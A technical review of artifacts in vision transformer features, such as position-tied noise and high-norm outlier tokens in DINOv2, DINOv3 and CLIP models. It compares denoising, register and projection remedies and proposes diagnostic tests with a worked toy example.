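The design of the denoiser also affects the result. Raw DINOv2 features score 83.60 on VOC 2012. A stack of convolutions lowered the score to 82.15 when it processed each token separately, and to 83.27 when it also used neighbouring tokens. The transformer block, which can compare tokens across the whole map, raised the score to 84.84 with its position embeddings and 84.81 without them. This tiny difference is surprising, because a correction that depends only on position should need to know the position. The block can probably infer the position from the noisy tokens themselves. Yang and colleagues kept the embeddings because the resulting maps looked better.

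The largest improvement is in object discovery. On VOC 2007, denoising raised the CorLoc of DINOv2-base from 30.8 to 58.0 when objects were located by the length of the output vectors. After denoising, patches on objects have longer vectors than patches on the background. Yang and colleagues did not train for this effect and describe it as emergent. This model has no high-norm outliers, so the gain can't come from removing them.

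### Averaged views and added registers

Chen and colleagues remove the noise without using an artifact field. Their method, Post Hoc Registers (PH-Reg), starts with two copies of a trained model. One copy, the teacher, stays frozen and produces clean target features. The other, the student, receives 16 register tokens and learns to produce the same features in a single pass.

The teacher sees ten versions of each image. The first is the original, and the others are shifted by up to 15% of the image's side in each direction and mirrored with a probability of one half, with white padding in the gaps. Chen and colleagues move each output vector back to the place in the image that it describes and take the mean over all views that cover that place:

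$$\mathbf{f}^* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{f}_k$$

The mean is the vector with the smallest total squared distance to the $n$ views, so an unconstrained semantic field would also converge to it under a squared-error loss. Computing the mean directly takes less than 200 milliseconds per image.

The student's loss combines cosine distance and mean squared error, as in the denoiser of Yang and colleagues. Chen and colleagues train only four parts of the student: the registers, the position embeddings, the layer that turns pixels into patch tokens, and the last transformer layer. They chose this set by measuring how closely the student matched its targets. Unfreezing the last transformer layer improved the match a great deal, while unfreezing the pixel layer alone made it slightly worse.

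The steps act on different artifacts. Averaging suppresses anything that doesn't move with the content, including position-tied noise and outliers that jump to another patch when the image shifts. It works regardless of a token's norm, which matters because Chen and colleagues found that the artifacts in OpenAI's CLIP and in OpenCLIP mostly have lower norms than the surrounding patches. In the student, the registers hold activations that would otherwise end up in patch tokens, as trained registers do. They don't directly affect the position signal at the input, but training can change that signal through the unfrozen position embeddings, and the last layer can cancel what remains.

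Averaging over ten small shifts can't remove every positional pattern. On DINOv2's 37 × 37 grid, a shift of 15% of the side is about five and a half patches, enough to blur a pattern that alternates from patch to patch. A slow ramp from top to bottom remains because the upward and downward shifts balance out, so the average is the same ramp. Mirroring cancels most of a left–right ramp, but the method doesn't mirror images vertically. Yang and colleagues use crops that move the content much further across the grid, and their artifact field can represent a ramp explicitly.

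The table compares the two methods using linear probes that Chen and colleagues ran on base-size models. DVT is the method from *Denoising Vision Transformers*. Lower depth error is better.

| Model | ADE20k (mIoU): raw / DVT / PH-Reg | NYU depth error: raw / DVT / PH-Reg |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 35.78 / 36.39 / 38.07 | 0.684 / 0.680 / 0.675 |
| OpenCLIP | 37.68 / 36.69 / 39.32 | 0.685 / 0.681 / 0.678 |
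| DFN-CLIP | 36.81 / 35.77 / 39.15 | 0.686 / 0.685 / 0.677 |
| DINOv2 | 47.82 / 48.86 / 48.66 | 0.457 / 0.433 / 0.431 |

PH-Reg outperforms DVT on all the CLIP-type models, but DVT is slightly better on DINOv2 segmentation. The DINOv2 gap is a little wider on VOC 2012, where DVT scores 85.43 and PH-Reg scores 84.85. Chen and colleagues attribute DVT's lead on DINOv2 to its fixed artifact term.

For the CLIP-type models, the comparison is confounded because Chen and colleagues also replace the attention in the teacher's last layer with NACLIP, an existing modification that makes patches attend to their neighbours. In zero-shot segmentation, CLIP labels patches by comparing them with text. Over eight benchmarks, OpenAI's CLIP averaged 32.21 mIoU when the last layer's values served directly as features, which is the student's output format. NACLIP averaged 39.41, NACLIP with DVT 39.91 and the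 PH-Reg student 41.85. Most of the student's 9.6-point gain could therefore come from NACLIP, and about 2.4 points from averaging, registers and further training. The DINOv2 results don't have this confound because that teacher is unmodified.

### Deleting positional directions

If a feature vector encodes position along a few fixed directions, a single matrix multiplication can remove them. *Franca* (Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues, 2025) uses such a multiplication in a step called RASA, for "removal of absolute spatial attributes". Franca is an openly released model built on the DINOv2 recipe without registers.

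They first show the problem by sorting patches from the COCO photographs into 65,000 clusters of similar features and measuring how widely each cluster spreads over the grid. Many DINOv2 clusters gather at a fixed location, which suggests that position and not content holds them together. RASA then repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear layer $\mathbf{W}$ with two rows to predict each patch's normalised row and column, $\mathbf{p}_i \in [0,1]^2$, from its feature $\mathbf{z}_i$, by minimising $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\lVert\sigma(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{z}_i) - \mathbf{p}_i\rVert_2^2$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function.
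2. Turn the two rows of $\mathbf{W}$ into perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{u}_r$ and $\mathbf{u}_c$.
3. Subtract from every feature its component along those vectors:

$$\mathbf{z}_i \leftarrow \left(\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{u}_r\mathbf{u}_r^\top - \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{u}_c^\top\right)\mathbf{z}_i$$

After one round, a new linear layer can usually still predict position from other directions, so Venkataramanan and colleagues use eight rounds, which remove at most 16 directions. They multiply the eight matrices into one and merge it into the last layer's weights, so the model runs no slower. About 10,000 unlabelled images are enough to train the linear layers.

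RASA makes the clusters spread more widely over the grid, but its effect on tasks is small. With Franca-base, a nearest-neighbour segmentation test rose from 76.2 to 76.7 mIoU on VOC and from 35.0 to 35.3 on ADE20k. The nearest-neighbour gain is also sensitive to the number of rounds. With two rounds instead of eight, the ADE20k score was 34.5, below the score without RASA. Linear-probe segmentation stayed at 89.4 on VOC and 46.0 on ADE20k, as expected, since a linear probe can learn to ignore such directions. These results isolate RASA's effect, and they do not show the "substantial gains" described in the paper's introduction.

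Because RASA predicts row and column linearly, it finds smooth ramps but can leave a grid pattern in place. Cuttano and colleagues avoid this limitation by estimating the directions from an image of random noise. They stack its output tokens into a matrix $\mathbf{F}^{noise}$ with one row per patch. A singular value decomposition $\mathbf{F}^{noise} = \mathbf{U}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{V}^\top$ gives the directions that account for most of this output. The first $s$ columns of $\mathbf{V}$ form a matrix $\mathbf{B}$, and the cleaned features of a real image are

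$$\tilde{\mathbf{F}} = \mathbf{F}\left(\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{B}\mathbf{B}^\top\right)$$

The method removes any pattern that the model produces from meaningless input, whatever the pattern's shape. The main test was in-context segmentation, where the model receives one image with an outlined object and must find the same kind of object in another. On COCO, the method raised DINOv3-large from 54.5 to 57.6 mIoU. Averaging the features over 4 randomly flipped and warped views gave 55.7, and 12 views gave 56.5 but required 12 passes through the network per image. Estimating the directions from ten simple images instead of one added only 0.1 point, so the subspace they span is stable.

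With $s = 500$, the projection removes almost half of DINOv3-large's 1,024 dimensions. To check whether it also removes content, Cuttano and colleagues compressed the original and cleaned features to their 32 leading principal components before matching points between photographs. Matching was 7.8 percentage points more accurate with the cleaned features, so position had been taking up much of the leading components. As $s$ grows further, the gain shrinks and eventually reverses. The benefit also varies with model size: in the full-dimensional matching test, DINOv3-large gained only 1.4 points at the middle tolerance, compared with 5.0 for DINOv3-base.

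The same idea works for unwanted signals other than position. *REBASE* (2026) projects out directions estimated from the background of the example image, so that a setting shared by two photographs doesn't distort the match.

Linear removal has helped DINOv3 much more than DINOv2 and similar models. It improved DINOv2 by just 0.3 points in the matching test and Franca by at most 0.5 in segmentation. Fitting the crops improved DINOv2 by 5.6 points in a nearest-neighbour test, though the tests differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, if a fixed set of positional directions were the main fault in DINOv2's features, deleting 500 of them should have helped more. Part of DINOv2's pattern may depend on the image, in which case a noise image would not reveal it. A good share of the improvement from the crops may also come from averaging and magnification.

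### The position information that tasks still need

Removing position information has a drawback in object detection. Yang and colleagues trained a detector to draw boxes around objects using frozen features, and at first the denoised features did no better than the raw ones. They suspected that the detector needs to know where a patch lies to predict box coordinates, and that denoising had removed much of this information, so they added fixed sine-wave position embeddings to the denoised features.

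With this change, DINOv2's mean average precision on VOC, which measures how accurately a detector finds and labels objects, rose from 81.4 with the raw features to 81.9, and DINO's rose from 76.4 to 77.1. Adding the same sine waves to the raw features raised DINOv2 only to 81.5 and lowered DINO to 75.8, so the embeddings alone don't explain the improvement. Yang and colleagues give no scores for denoised features without the sine waves, so the size of the original loss is unknown.

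The repair suggests that detection needs the position but not the network's original encoding of it. Sine waves are the same for every image and vary in a regular way, so a detector can easily learn to use or ignore them. The original signal, by contrast, is mixed with the content and differs from model to model.

Cuttano and colleagues deal with the conflict by keeping both versions of the features. They use the cleaned features to compare patches across two images, because an object may be in a different place in each image and position would then be misleading. They use the original features to group patches within one image, because neighbouring patches often belong to the same object. Keeping both versions takes little extra computation when the cleaning step is a single matrix. It is also possible with the denoiser of Yang and colleagues, which sits on top of an unchanged network. With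 PH-Reg, the user would have to store and run the original model as well.

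## How can the two artifacts be told apart?

The opposite findings on DINOv2-base show why checking a model in only one way isn't enough. Yang and colleagues saw clear artifacts in its principal components, while Baxevanakis and colleagues saw almost none in its norms. Both groups loaded their models from TIMM, a public library of pretrained vision networks, so they probably used the same weights.

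The disagreement extends beyond this model. Yang and colleagues found similar patterns in DINOv2 models from small to large, and presented this as evidence against the claim of Darcet and colleagues that only large models have artifacts. Both observations can be true because they concern different defects. Darcet and colleagues counted tokens with very high norms, and Yang and colleagues note that the artifacts in small and base models can't be found by looking for extreme norms. Diagnosing a given model takes several tests, since each can detect one defect and miss the other.

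### A toy example

In an invented example, a network gives each patch two numbers, called channels, and each image is a row of four patches. Channel 1 holds position-tied noise, which is 2, 1, −1, −2 from left to right in every image. Channel 2 is zero except at one outlier per image, where it is 50. The outlier falls on a different patch in each of the four images. The images have no content, to keep the arithmetic simple. The table gives both channels for each patch.

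| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 2, **50** | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | −2, 0 |
| Image B | 2, 0 | 1, **50** | −1, 0 | −2, 0 |
| Image C | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, **50** | −2, 0 |
| Image D | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | −2, **50** |
| Mean per position | 2, 12.5 | 1, 12.5 | −1, 12.5 | −2, 12.5 |
| Median per position | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | −2, 0 |

The mean contains the position term plus 12.5 from the outliers. The median contains only the position term, because three of the four values in channel 2 are zero at every position.

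A norm threshold can identify only the outliers. Ordinary tokens have a norm of 1 or 2 and outliers have a norm just over 50, so any cutoff in between separates them. The position term is hard to detect from norms. For example, patches 1 and 4 have the same norm, although their values are opposite.

Principal components can also be misleading when both defects are present. Over all 16 tokens, channel 2 has a variance of 468.75 and channel 1 a variance of 2.5, so the first component is channel 2, with 99.5% of the variance. A real feature map has hundreds of channels, but the picture shows only three components, so outliers could keep position-tied noise from appearing in it. Removing the outliers before computing the components avoids this.

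In this example, the outliers add the same 12.5 at every position, so subtracting the average over positions would remove it. Real outliers occur more often at some positions than at others. If two of the four outliers had fallen on patch 4, its mean in channel 2 would be 25. Its median would also be 25, because a median is only reliable while outliers make up less than half of the values.

### Five tests

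The table lists what each test should show if a model has only one of the two defects.

| Test | Position-tied noise | High-norm outlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram of token norms | One peak | A small second peak at much higher norms |
| Median at each grid position over many images | A pattern across the grid | Almost no trace |
| Zero input | A pattern like the one on photographs | No clear prediction |
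| Crop shifted by one patch | The pattern stays at the same grid positions | Outliers often jump to other patches |
| Linear probes | Position is easy to predict from most tokens | Outliers reveal the image class better than other tokens do |

### The norm histogram

The first test should be a histogram of patch token norms, because outliers distort some of the later tests. The histogram should cover every patch token from a few thousand images, with norms taken before the final LayerNorm. Outliers are only about 2% of tokens in DINOv2-giant, so their peak may be invisible unless the count axis is logarithmic. The gap between the outlier peak and the main peak gives a cutoff for that model.

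Baxevanakis and colleagues compared histograms of token norms from three models over 5,000 ImageNet images. OpenCLIP-base has two peaks, DINOv2-base has one narrow, symmetric peak, and DeiT-III-small has one peak with a long tail. They report that artifacts in their maps are worst where the second peak is distinct, which is almost guaranteed because the maps and histograms plot the same norms. A single peak means that a model has no distinct group of high-norm tokens, but it may still have position-tied noise.

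The result also depends on the layer. Baxevanakis and colleagues plotted norm maps for every layer of DINOv2-large. The maps got worse after the middle layers, improved for a few layers, and then got worse again. Anyone who uses features from an intermediate layer should therefore plot the histogram for that layer.

Checking the location and direction of long vectors helps to avoid mistaking useful content for an artifact. In some feature maps, such as the denoised features of Yang and colleagues, the longest vectors lie on the main object. High-norm outliers typically lie on uniform background and, at least in DINOv2-giant, point in nearly the same direction.

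### The per-position median

The second test is to take the median of each channel at each grid position over many images, then subtract the channel's median over all positions. What remains depends on position and is common to most of the images.

The mean is risky here because outliers could produce stripes in a map of the means that look like position-tied noise. Darcet and colleagues found that in the official DINOv2 model, more than 20% of the tokens at some grid positions are outliers, and these positions form vertical stripes. Outliers all point in nearly the same direction, so their contributions to the mean add up. If 20% of the tokens at a position were outliers with the average norm that Wang and colleagues measured in DINOv2-giant, they would contribute a vector of length 87 to the mean, which is longer than an average normal token.

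The median changes much less. If 20% of the values in a channel are outliers on the same side, the overall median equals the 62.5th percentile of the normal values. For a bell-shaped distribution, that is about a third of a standard deviation from their median. Discarding all tokens above the norm cutoff removes this error too.

The choice of images can also cause errors. A median cancels gradients that differ from image to image, but not those that most photographs share. Images with no preferred direction are safer, but even apparently uniform ones need checking. Pawlowsky and colleagues ran their position test on the version of DINOv2 they had retrained with ALiBi. The test's $R^2$ was negative on micrographs and random noise, but 0.26 on photographs of everyday textures. They suggest the test picked up real gradients of colour, contrast or depth in some of the textures.

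Clustering the features of a single uniform image gives a quick visual check. Pawlowsky and colleagues applied $k$-means, which groups similar vectors, to features from a microscope image of a metal alloy. The alloy looks much the same everywhere, yet the DINOv2 clusters divided the image by position. They chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such a split occurs.

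### Zero inputs and shifted crops

The zero-input test can show that a network produces a pattern from position alone, but it is little help with outliers. Every patch in a tensor of zeros is equally uninformative, so there is no reason to expect an outlier on one patch over another. Because the input never changes, any outlier that does appear will be in the same place each time. A bright spot in the zero-input norm map is therefore not enough to diagnose position-tied noise. Repeating the test with several images of random noise helps, because a spot that moves between them isn't fixed to the grid.

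The shift test, which Ro and colleagues used on CLIP, compares two crops of one photograph offset by one patch. A pattern that stays at the same grid positions is position-tied, and one that moves with the objects probably reflects their content. Outliers often jump to a different patch, so they may do neither.

Chen and colleagues observed that artifacts do not move with the content when the image shifts. This suggests that the artifacts don't simply represent what a patch shows, but both kinds of artifact could behave this way. Telling them apart requires checking whether the artifact stayed at its grid position, as position-tied noise would, or jumped to another. This check must be repeated over many images because a single outlier can stay in place by chance.

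Chen and colleagues shift the image and fill the gap with white, which can distort the result by creating a uniform area of the kind where outliers tend to appear. Cutting both crops from a larger photograph avoids this. The shift should also be one patch, not two, because a pattern that alternates from patch to patch looks the same after a two-patch shift, whether it follows the grid or the content.

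### Probes and interventions

Linear probes test what the suspect tokens contain. As a control for their position probes, Pawlowsky and colleagues trained probes to predict random values instead of coordinates, and these scored low for all the models they tried. The high position scores are therefore not just a result of fitting a flexible model to a few patches.

A probe that predicts only rows and columns can miss position-tied noise. A pattern of rings around the centre, for example, has no overall trend from left to right or top to bottom. Pawlowsky and colleagues therefore also used distance from the centre as a target, and found DINOv2 channels that follow it in very different images. Finding a few such channels isn't enough to measure the whole effect. When they set the four most positional channels of DINOv2-small to zero, $R^2$ on micrographs fell only from 0.86 to 0.84, so many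 other channels must also carry the position signal. A high $R^2$ doesn't show that position forms a visible pattern, so the other tests are still needed.

The second probe predicts the image's class from a single token. The dataset should have classes that a background patch can't reveal, because otherwise normal tokens also score well and the outliers might seem nearly ordinary. On CUB, a dataset of bird species, Darcet and colleagues got 18.6% accuracy from normal tokens and 84.9% from outliers. On CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes, the figures were 97.1% and 99.3%.

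Researchers who can edit a model's activations can also test whether suspect tokens are high-norm outliers by trying to move them. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang and colleagues edited register neurons to arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. If moving these neurons' activations also moves an artifact, the artifact comes from high-norm outliers. A pattern that remains in the map after the outliers have moved to an extra token must have another cause.

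DINOv2-base seems to have position-tied noise but no high-norm outliers. Its feature norms have a single peak, its features show patterns even when the input is zero, and they correlate with position. Baxevanakis and colleagues' description of these features as clean is therefore accurate only for their norms.

### Low-norm artifacts

Chen and colleagues found artifacts with unusually low norms in OpenAI's CLIP and in OpenCLIP. In DFN-CLIP and DINOv2, the artifacts have higher norms than the patches around them. The three CLIP-type models have very similar training objectives, so Chen and colleagues suspect that other aspects of training affect the norm.

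For OpenCLIP, this seems to contradict Baxevanakis and colleagues, who found a distinct group of high-norm tokens in the base model, and Jiang and colleagues, who moved such tokens around. The groups may have used different checkpoints or measured different vectors. In the last layer of OpenCLIP-base, Baxevanakis and colleagues found clusters of tokens with unusually short queries, keys and values. The same tokens had unusually long vectors at the output.

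Chen and colleagues use the last layer's values as CLIP's features in their segmentation experiments. If their norm maps also use these values, their low-norm artifacts could be the same tokens as the other groups' high-norm outliers. Measuring the norms of the values and the output tokens in one checkpoint, on the same images, would settle this.

How a token's query, key and value lengths relate to its output length varies by model. In DINOv2-large, Baxevanakis and colleagues found tokens with long keys but short queries and values, and only a few of them were still long at the output. In DeiT-III-medium, many tokens had short queries, keys and values, but none stood out at the output. Anyone testing norms should therefore check for unusually short vectors as well as long ones, and report which vectors they measured.

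If a model has short output tokens that look like artifacts, the remaining tests still apply. The tokens would resemble high-norm outliers in everything but length if they jump when the crop shifts and the image class can be predicted from them. If they are short at the same grid positions in every image, they would be a form of position-tied noise.

### Long tails

DeiT-III-small is hard to classify because no gap separates its high-norm tokens from the rest. Its token norms mainly range from 200 to 900, with a tail extending to about 1,400. Baxevanakis and colleagues describe the result as scattered visual noise and distinguish it from the clear artifacts of OpenCLIP-base. The largest norms are less than three times the middle of the main range, compared with a tenfold difference in DINOv2-giant.

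Any cutoff in such a distribution is arbitrary, and tokens just above it may hardly differ from those just below. Sorting the tokens by norm and checking how their other properties change is more informative. If the highest-norm tokens share a direction and predict the image class unusually well, the tail is probably a weak form of outlier behaviour. If they come from the same grid positions in every image, part of the tail is position-tied. The tail could also reflect image content, since a network may give higher norms to patches that matter for its task.

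### Pyramid and windowed transformers

The expected results in the table of tests come from plain vision transformers, which keep the same grid of patches throughout. Hierarchical vision transformers start with small patches and merge them in later layers, so the final grid is much coarser. Baxevanakis and colleagues tested two of them. PVT-b2, a Pyramid Vision Transformer with 25.4 million parameters, shrinks the grid using convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels or tokens. Swin-S, a Swin Transformer, restricts attention to local windows and shifts the windows between layers. Neither model has a [CLS] token.

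As with the plain models, Baxevanakis and colleagues counted the 2% of tokens with the highest norms as outliers.

| Probe result (normal / outlier) | Swin-S | PVT-b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position accuracy (%) | 19.44 / 13.38 | 37.84 / 100.00 |
| Average position error (patches) | 2.67 / 2.59 | 1.21 / 0 |
| Pixel error | 3945 / 3687 | 3826 / 5132 |
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 74.12 / 76.16 | 69.29 / 63.54 |

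In Swin-S, high-norm tokens cluster on meaningful parts of the image rather than appearing as isolated spots. They are slightly better than normal tokens at predicting both the pixels and the image class. This pattern doesn't match either artifact, and these tokens may mark patches useful for recognising the image.

PVT-b2's norm histogram has two distinct peaks, but its outliers behave very differently from those of DINOv2-giant. They predict the image class less accurately than normal tokens do, and they predict their own position perfectly. They also aren't concentrated in redundant patches, since the similarity between neighbouring patches right after the patch embedding layer was close to zero for outliers and normal tokens alike.

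Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the perfect score to the convolutions, which preserve spatial relationships at every stage. They found that the probe's accuracy rose steadily as they narrowed the test from the top 50% of tokens by norm to the top 2%, and concluded that tokens with higher norms contain more positional information. The convolutions may explain why positional information survives in this network, but they act on all tokens, so they don't explain on their own why the probe located only 37.84% of the normal ones.

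A simpler explanation is that the outliers always fall in the same place. The final grid has 7 × 7 cells, so 2% of the tokens is about one per image (0.98). If the longest token were in the same cell every time, a probe could reach 100% accuracy and zero error by predicting that cell for every long vector. This would also fit the steady rise in accuracy, because a stricter cutoff would leave fewer cells for the probe to distinguish. The explanation is an inference, since Baxevanakis and colleagues don't report how the outliers are distributed over the grid.

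One possible cause is the padding that convolutions usually add around an image. It makes a corner cell's input differ from a central cell's in every image, and the network could turn that difference into a long vector. Alternatively, the outliers may appear all over the grid and encode their position perfectly. To decide between these explanations, one could count how often each cell contains an outlier, as Darcet and colleagues did for DINOv2, and compare the probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common cell.

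If the outliers stay in one cell, they are both high-norm and position-tied. They would appear as a second peak in the norm histogram and would also show up in the per-position median, because they would make up more than half of the values at that position.

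## Do registers remove position-tied noise?

Darcet and colleagues ran the most direct test, although their aim was to find out whether registers change what ordinary patch tokens contain. They compared a DINOv2 model trained without registers with one trained with four, probably at the Large size they used elsewhere. A linear probe that predicted each patch's grid position from its output token was right for 66.3% of the normal tokens in the first model and 65.8% of the patch tokens in the second. A second probe, which reconstructed the patch's pixels, had an error of 15.9 without registers and 16.0 with them. Registers removed the outliers but left the position signal in the other patches almost unchanged.

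The first figure excludes outliers, whose position is harder to predict. The second covers every patch, because the model with registers has no outliers among its patches. Across all patches, then, registers may have made position slightly easier to read. But the models come from separate training runs, so a difference of half a point is weak evidence that registers made position either easier or harder to read.

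### Readable position and harmful position

A probe measures how easily position can be read from the features, but it doesn't measure how much harm position does. Suppose one channel of a token encodes the patch's column. Dividing that channel by 100 hardly affects a linear probe, because the probe can make that channel's weight 100 times larger. But the channel's contribution to the squared distance between two patches falls by a factor of 10,000. Clustering, matching and object discovery have no trained weights that could compensate, so the size of the position signal affects their results.

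Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, measured that size. If $\mathbf{P}$ projects onto the directions that carry the positional pattern, the squared distance between the features of patches $a$ and $b$ splits into two parts:

$$\lVert\mathbf{f}_a - \mathbf{f}_b\rVert^2 = \lVert\mathbf{P}(\mathbf{f}_a - \mathbf{f}_b)\rVert^2 + \lVert(\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{P})(\mathbf{f}_a - \mathbf{f}_b)\rVert^2$$

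The first part makes up a share $\rho = \mathrm{tr}(\mathbf{P}\boldsymbol{\Sigma})/\mathrm{tr}\,\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ of the total over all pairs of patches in an image, where $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ is the covariance of the patch features. If $\rho$ is large, these few directions largely determine which patches look alike.

To find the directions, they fed each model an image of white noise and took the last layer's keys. They ordered the directions by variance and kept them, from the highest down, until neighbouring patches no longer had similar values along the next one. The noise pixels are independent, so any smooth pattern in the keys must come from the network.

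On photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, 62 of the 768 directions accounted for 53% of the variance in DINOv2-base, and 13 accounted for 65% in DINOv3-base. These shares include any image content that varies along the same directions, so they may overstate the noise. In the original DINO, the directions accounted for little more than their proportional share of the variance, even though Pawlowsky and colleagues could predict position from DINO-base almost as well as from DINOv2-base.

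Lin and colleagues also tested whether the pattern itself causes harm by adding DINOv3-base's noise pattern to the keys of DINO-base. Object discovery got worse as the pattern's share of the variance grew, falling to DINOv3-base's level at about the share found in that model. Shuffling the pattern among the patches, so that it no longer followed the grid, did just as much damage, so the harm came from the pattern's share of the variance rather than the position it encoded.

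The probe of Darcet and colleagues therefore can't show whether registers reduce the weight of position in the features, because a model with registers could give position less weight and still keep it just as readable.

### Denoising a model that already has registers

Yang and colleagues came closer to measuring the harm by applying their denoiser to the base-size DINOv2-reg. If registers had already removed the noise, denoising should have improved the scores only slightly. The table gives each score as raw / denoised, and higher scores are better.

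| Test | DINOv2-base | DINOv2-reg-base |
|---|---|---|
| VOC 2012 segmentation (mIoU) | 83.60 / 84.84 | 83.64 / 84.50 |
| ADE20k segmentation (mIoU) | 47.29 / 48.66 | 48.22 / 49.34 |
| NYU depth (%) | 86.88 / 87.58 | 87.88 / 88.26 |
| VOC object detection (mean average precision) | 81.4 / 81.9 | 80.9 / 81.4 |
| VOC 2007 object discovery (CorLoc) | 30.8 / 58.0 | 38.0 / 56.1 |
| VOC 2012 object discovery (CorLoc) | 35.9 / 60.3 | 41.5 / 59.3 |
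| COCO 20k object discovery (CorLoc) | 23.4 / 46.7 | 26.9 / 45.5 |

With registers, the segmentation gains are 70% to 80% as large as without them, and the depth gain is about half as large. Yang and colleagues also report weak artifacts in the colour maps of DINOv2-reg. Both observations suggest that registers leave some of the noise, but there are several reasons for caution.

DINOv2-base has no high-norm outliers, so registers had none to remove at that size. The experiment shows that noise can remain in a model with registers, but not what happens to that noise in a large model, where registers do change the patch tokens. Removing outliers also can't explain why the artifacts look weaker in DINOv2-reg than in DINOv2 even at base size. The smaller DINOv2 models were distilled from the giant one, so the register version may have learned cleaner features from a teacher with registers. Differences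 between training runs could also be responsible.

Some of the gain from denoising may also come from averaging over crops and from the added transformer block, rather than from removing noise. In a control for object detection, adding fixed sine waves to the register model's raw features raised the score from 80.9 to 81.2. The denoised features received the same sine waves, so denoising itself can account for only 0.2 of the 0.5-point gain.

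Object discovery improved by far the most, but its gain is also the hardest to interpret. The test located objects by vector length, and denoising has the side effect of lengthening the vectors on objects, which may account for much of the 18-point gain on VOC 2007.

Yang and colleagues also point out that the public DINOv2-reg scored 38.0, well below the 55.4 that Darcet and colleagues reported for their own model. But the Darcet model was Large, and its score came from keys. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* reports 56.2 for the public Large model with registers, using the best choice of keys, queries or values. The 38.0 therefore probably reflects the model's size or the use of vector lengths, not a fault in the public models generally.

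The segmentation results are the better evidence. They suggest that the remaining noise lowers the mIoU of a base-size DINOv2-reg by at most about one point, because a trained linear layer can filter out much of it.

### The claim that registers solve the problem

Darcet and colleagues write in their abstract that registers fix "that problem entirely". They mean the problem of high-norm tokens, since they define an artifact by the length of its output vector. The claim holds for the three models they trained, where histograms of output norms no longer show outliers among the patch tokens.

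The paper's other evidence is visual: norm maps, attention maps and maps of the first principal component. The finding that one register is enough comes from attention maps. Position-tied noise can go undetected in all of these maps. Even the first principal component may mostly separate object from background and miss a pattern that lies in other directions. These results are therefore consistent with the weak artifacts that Yang and colleagues saw in three components.

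The position probe also supports the narrow reading of the claim. Darcet and colleagues present its result as a benefit, because it shows that registers remove the outliers without disturbing what the other patches encode. If those patches contained position-tied noise before, there is no reason to expect registers to remove it.

Test-time registers have the same limitation because they leave the position embeddings unchanged. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* lists positional encodings among the components its method does not address, but only as a possible cause of high-norm tokens.

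Some later work treats the two defects separately. *ElasticDino* describes registers as a remedy for global information that leaks into patch features, and denoising as a remedy for artifacts from positional encodings. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang study global information in background patches that have ordinary norms. Their results are a reason to doubt that registers remove every defect, but they don't address position-tied noise.

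### DINOv3 has registers and a strong positional bias

DINOv3 combines registers with a rotary embedding. According to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025), it builds on DINOv2 with registers and expresses patch positions as coordinates between −1 and 1. Pawlowsky and colleagues write that the switch to rotary embeddings was "ostensibly to avoid positional leakage into the features", but DINOv3 had the highest position score of all the models they tested.

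Cuttano and colleagues saw the effect of this leakage when they compared the feature of one point on an object with every patch of a second photograph. With DINOv3, patches at the same position in the frame matched the point regardless of their content, especially in plain background. This pattern was mostly absent in DINOv2.

The bias also changes how the two models compare. In the SPair-71k matching test, DINOv3-base trailed DINOv2 by 5.5 percentage points at the middle tolerance, but by only 0.8 points after Cuttano and colleagues removed the directions estimated from a noise image.

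The size of the effect, measured by matching accuracy, varies between models. Accuracies are in per cent (original / cleaned), and the tolerance is the largest error, in normalised distance, that still counts as a match.

| Model | Tolerance 0.10 | Tolerance 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-small | 43.8 / 45.7 | 59.8 / 62.6 |
| DINOv3-base | 45.0 / 50.0 | 59.8 / 66.4 |
| DINOv3-large | 50.6 / 52.0 | 66.4 / 68.6 |

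All three sizes improve, but the base model gains far more than the others, so the harm doesn't simply grow or shrink with size.

Lin and colleagues measured the pattern itself by feeding each model eight different images of white noise. They stored the last-layer keys of each image as a matrix $\mathbf{R}_i$ with one row per patch, after subtracting the average over patches. Their index compares the average of the first four matrices with the average of the last four:

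$$\kappa = \frac{\left\langle \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\mathbf{R}_i,\; \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=5}^{8}\mathbf{R}_i \right\rangle}{\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\lVert\mathbf{R}_i\rVert^2}$$

The two groups share only the network and the grid, so $\kappa$ is the fraction of the variation between patches that depends on position alone. It is 1 if every noise image gives the same keys and 0 if no pattern recurs across images. Averaged over model sizes, it was 0.22 for DINO, 0.76 for DINOv2 and 0.95 for DINOv3, which was trained with registers.

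To test the effect on real photographs, Lin and colleagues shrank the affected directions until each had the typical variance of the other directions on noise. They then ran TokenCut, which divides an image's patches into two groups by the similarity of their keys. The table shows CorLoc on VOC 2007 before and after the correction.

| Size | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40.7 / 63.4 | 39.6 / 65.4 |
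| Base | 47.7 / 65.4 | 42.5 / 68.1 |
| Large | 46.4 / 65.5 | 39.9 / 63.2 |

The gains were similar on VOC 2012 and COCO, which were not used to choose the cutoff for the directions. Shrinking the same number of random directions left DINOv3-base at 42.6 and lowered DINOv2-base to 39.9, so the choice of directions matters. The keys still contained information about objects, but the positional pattern outweighed it.

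### Two apparent contradictions

These results seem to conflict with those of Cuttano and colleagues, who improved DINOv2 by only 0.3 points. Both groups estimated the noise from a meaningless image, but Lin and colleagues corrected last-layer keys to compare patches within an image, while Cuttano and colleagues corrected output features to compare patches across images. The positional pattern may be much stronger in DINOv2's keys than in its output. If it is weak in the output tokens, that would also explain why denoising improves segmentation by only about one point.

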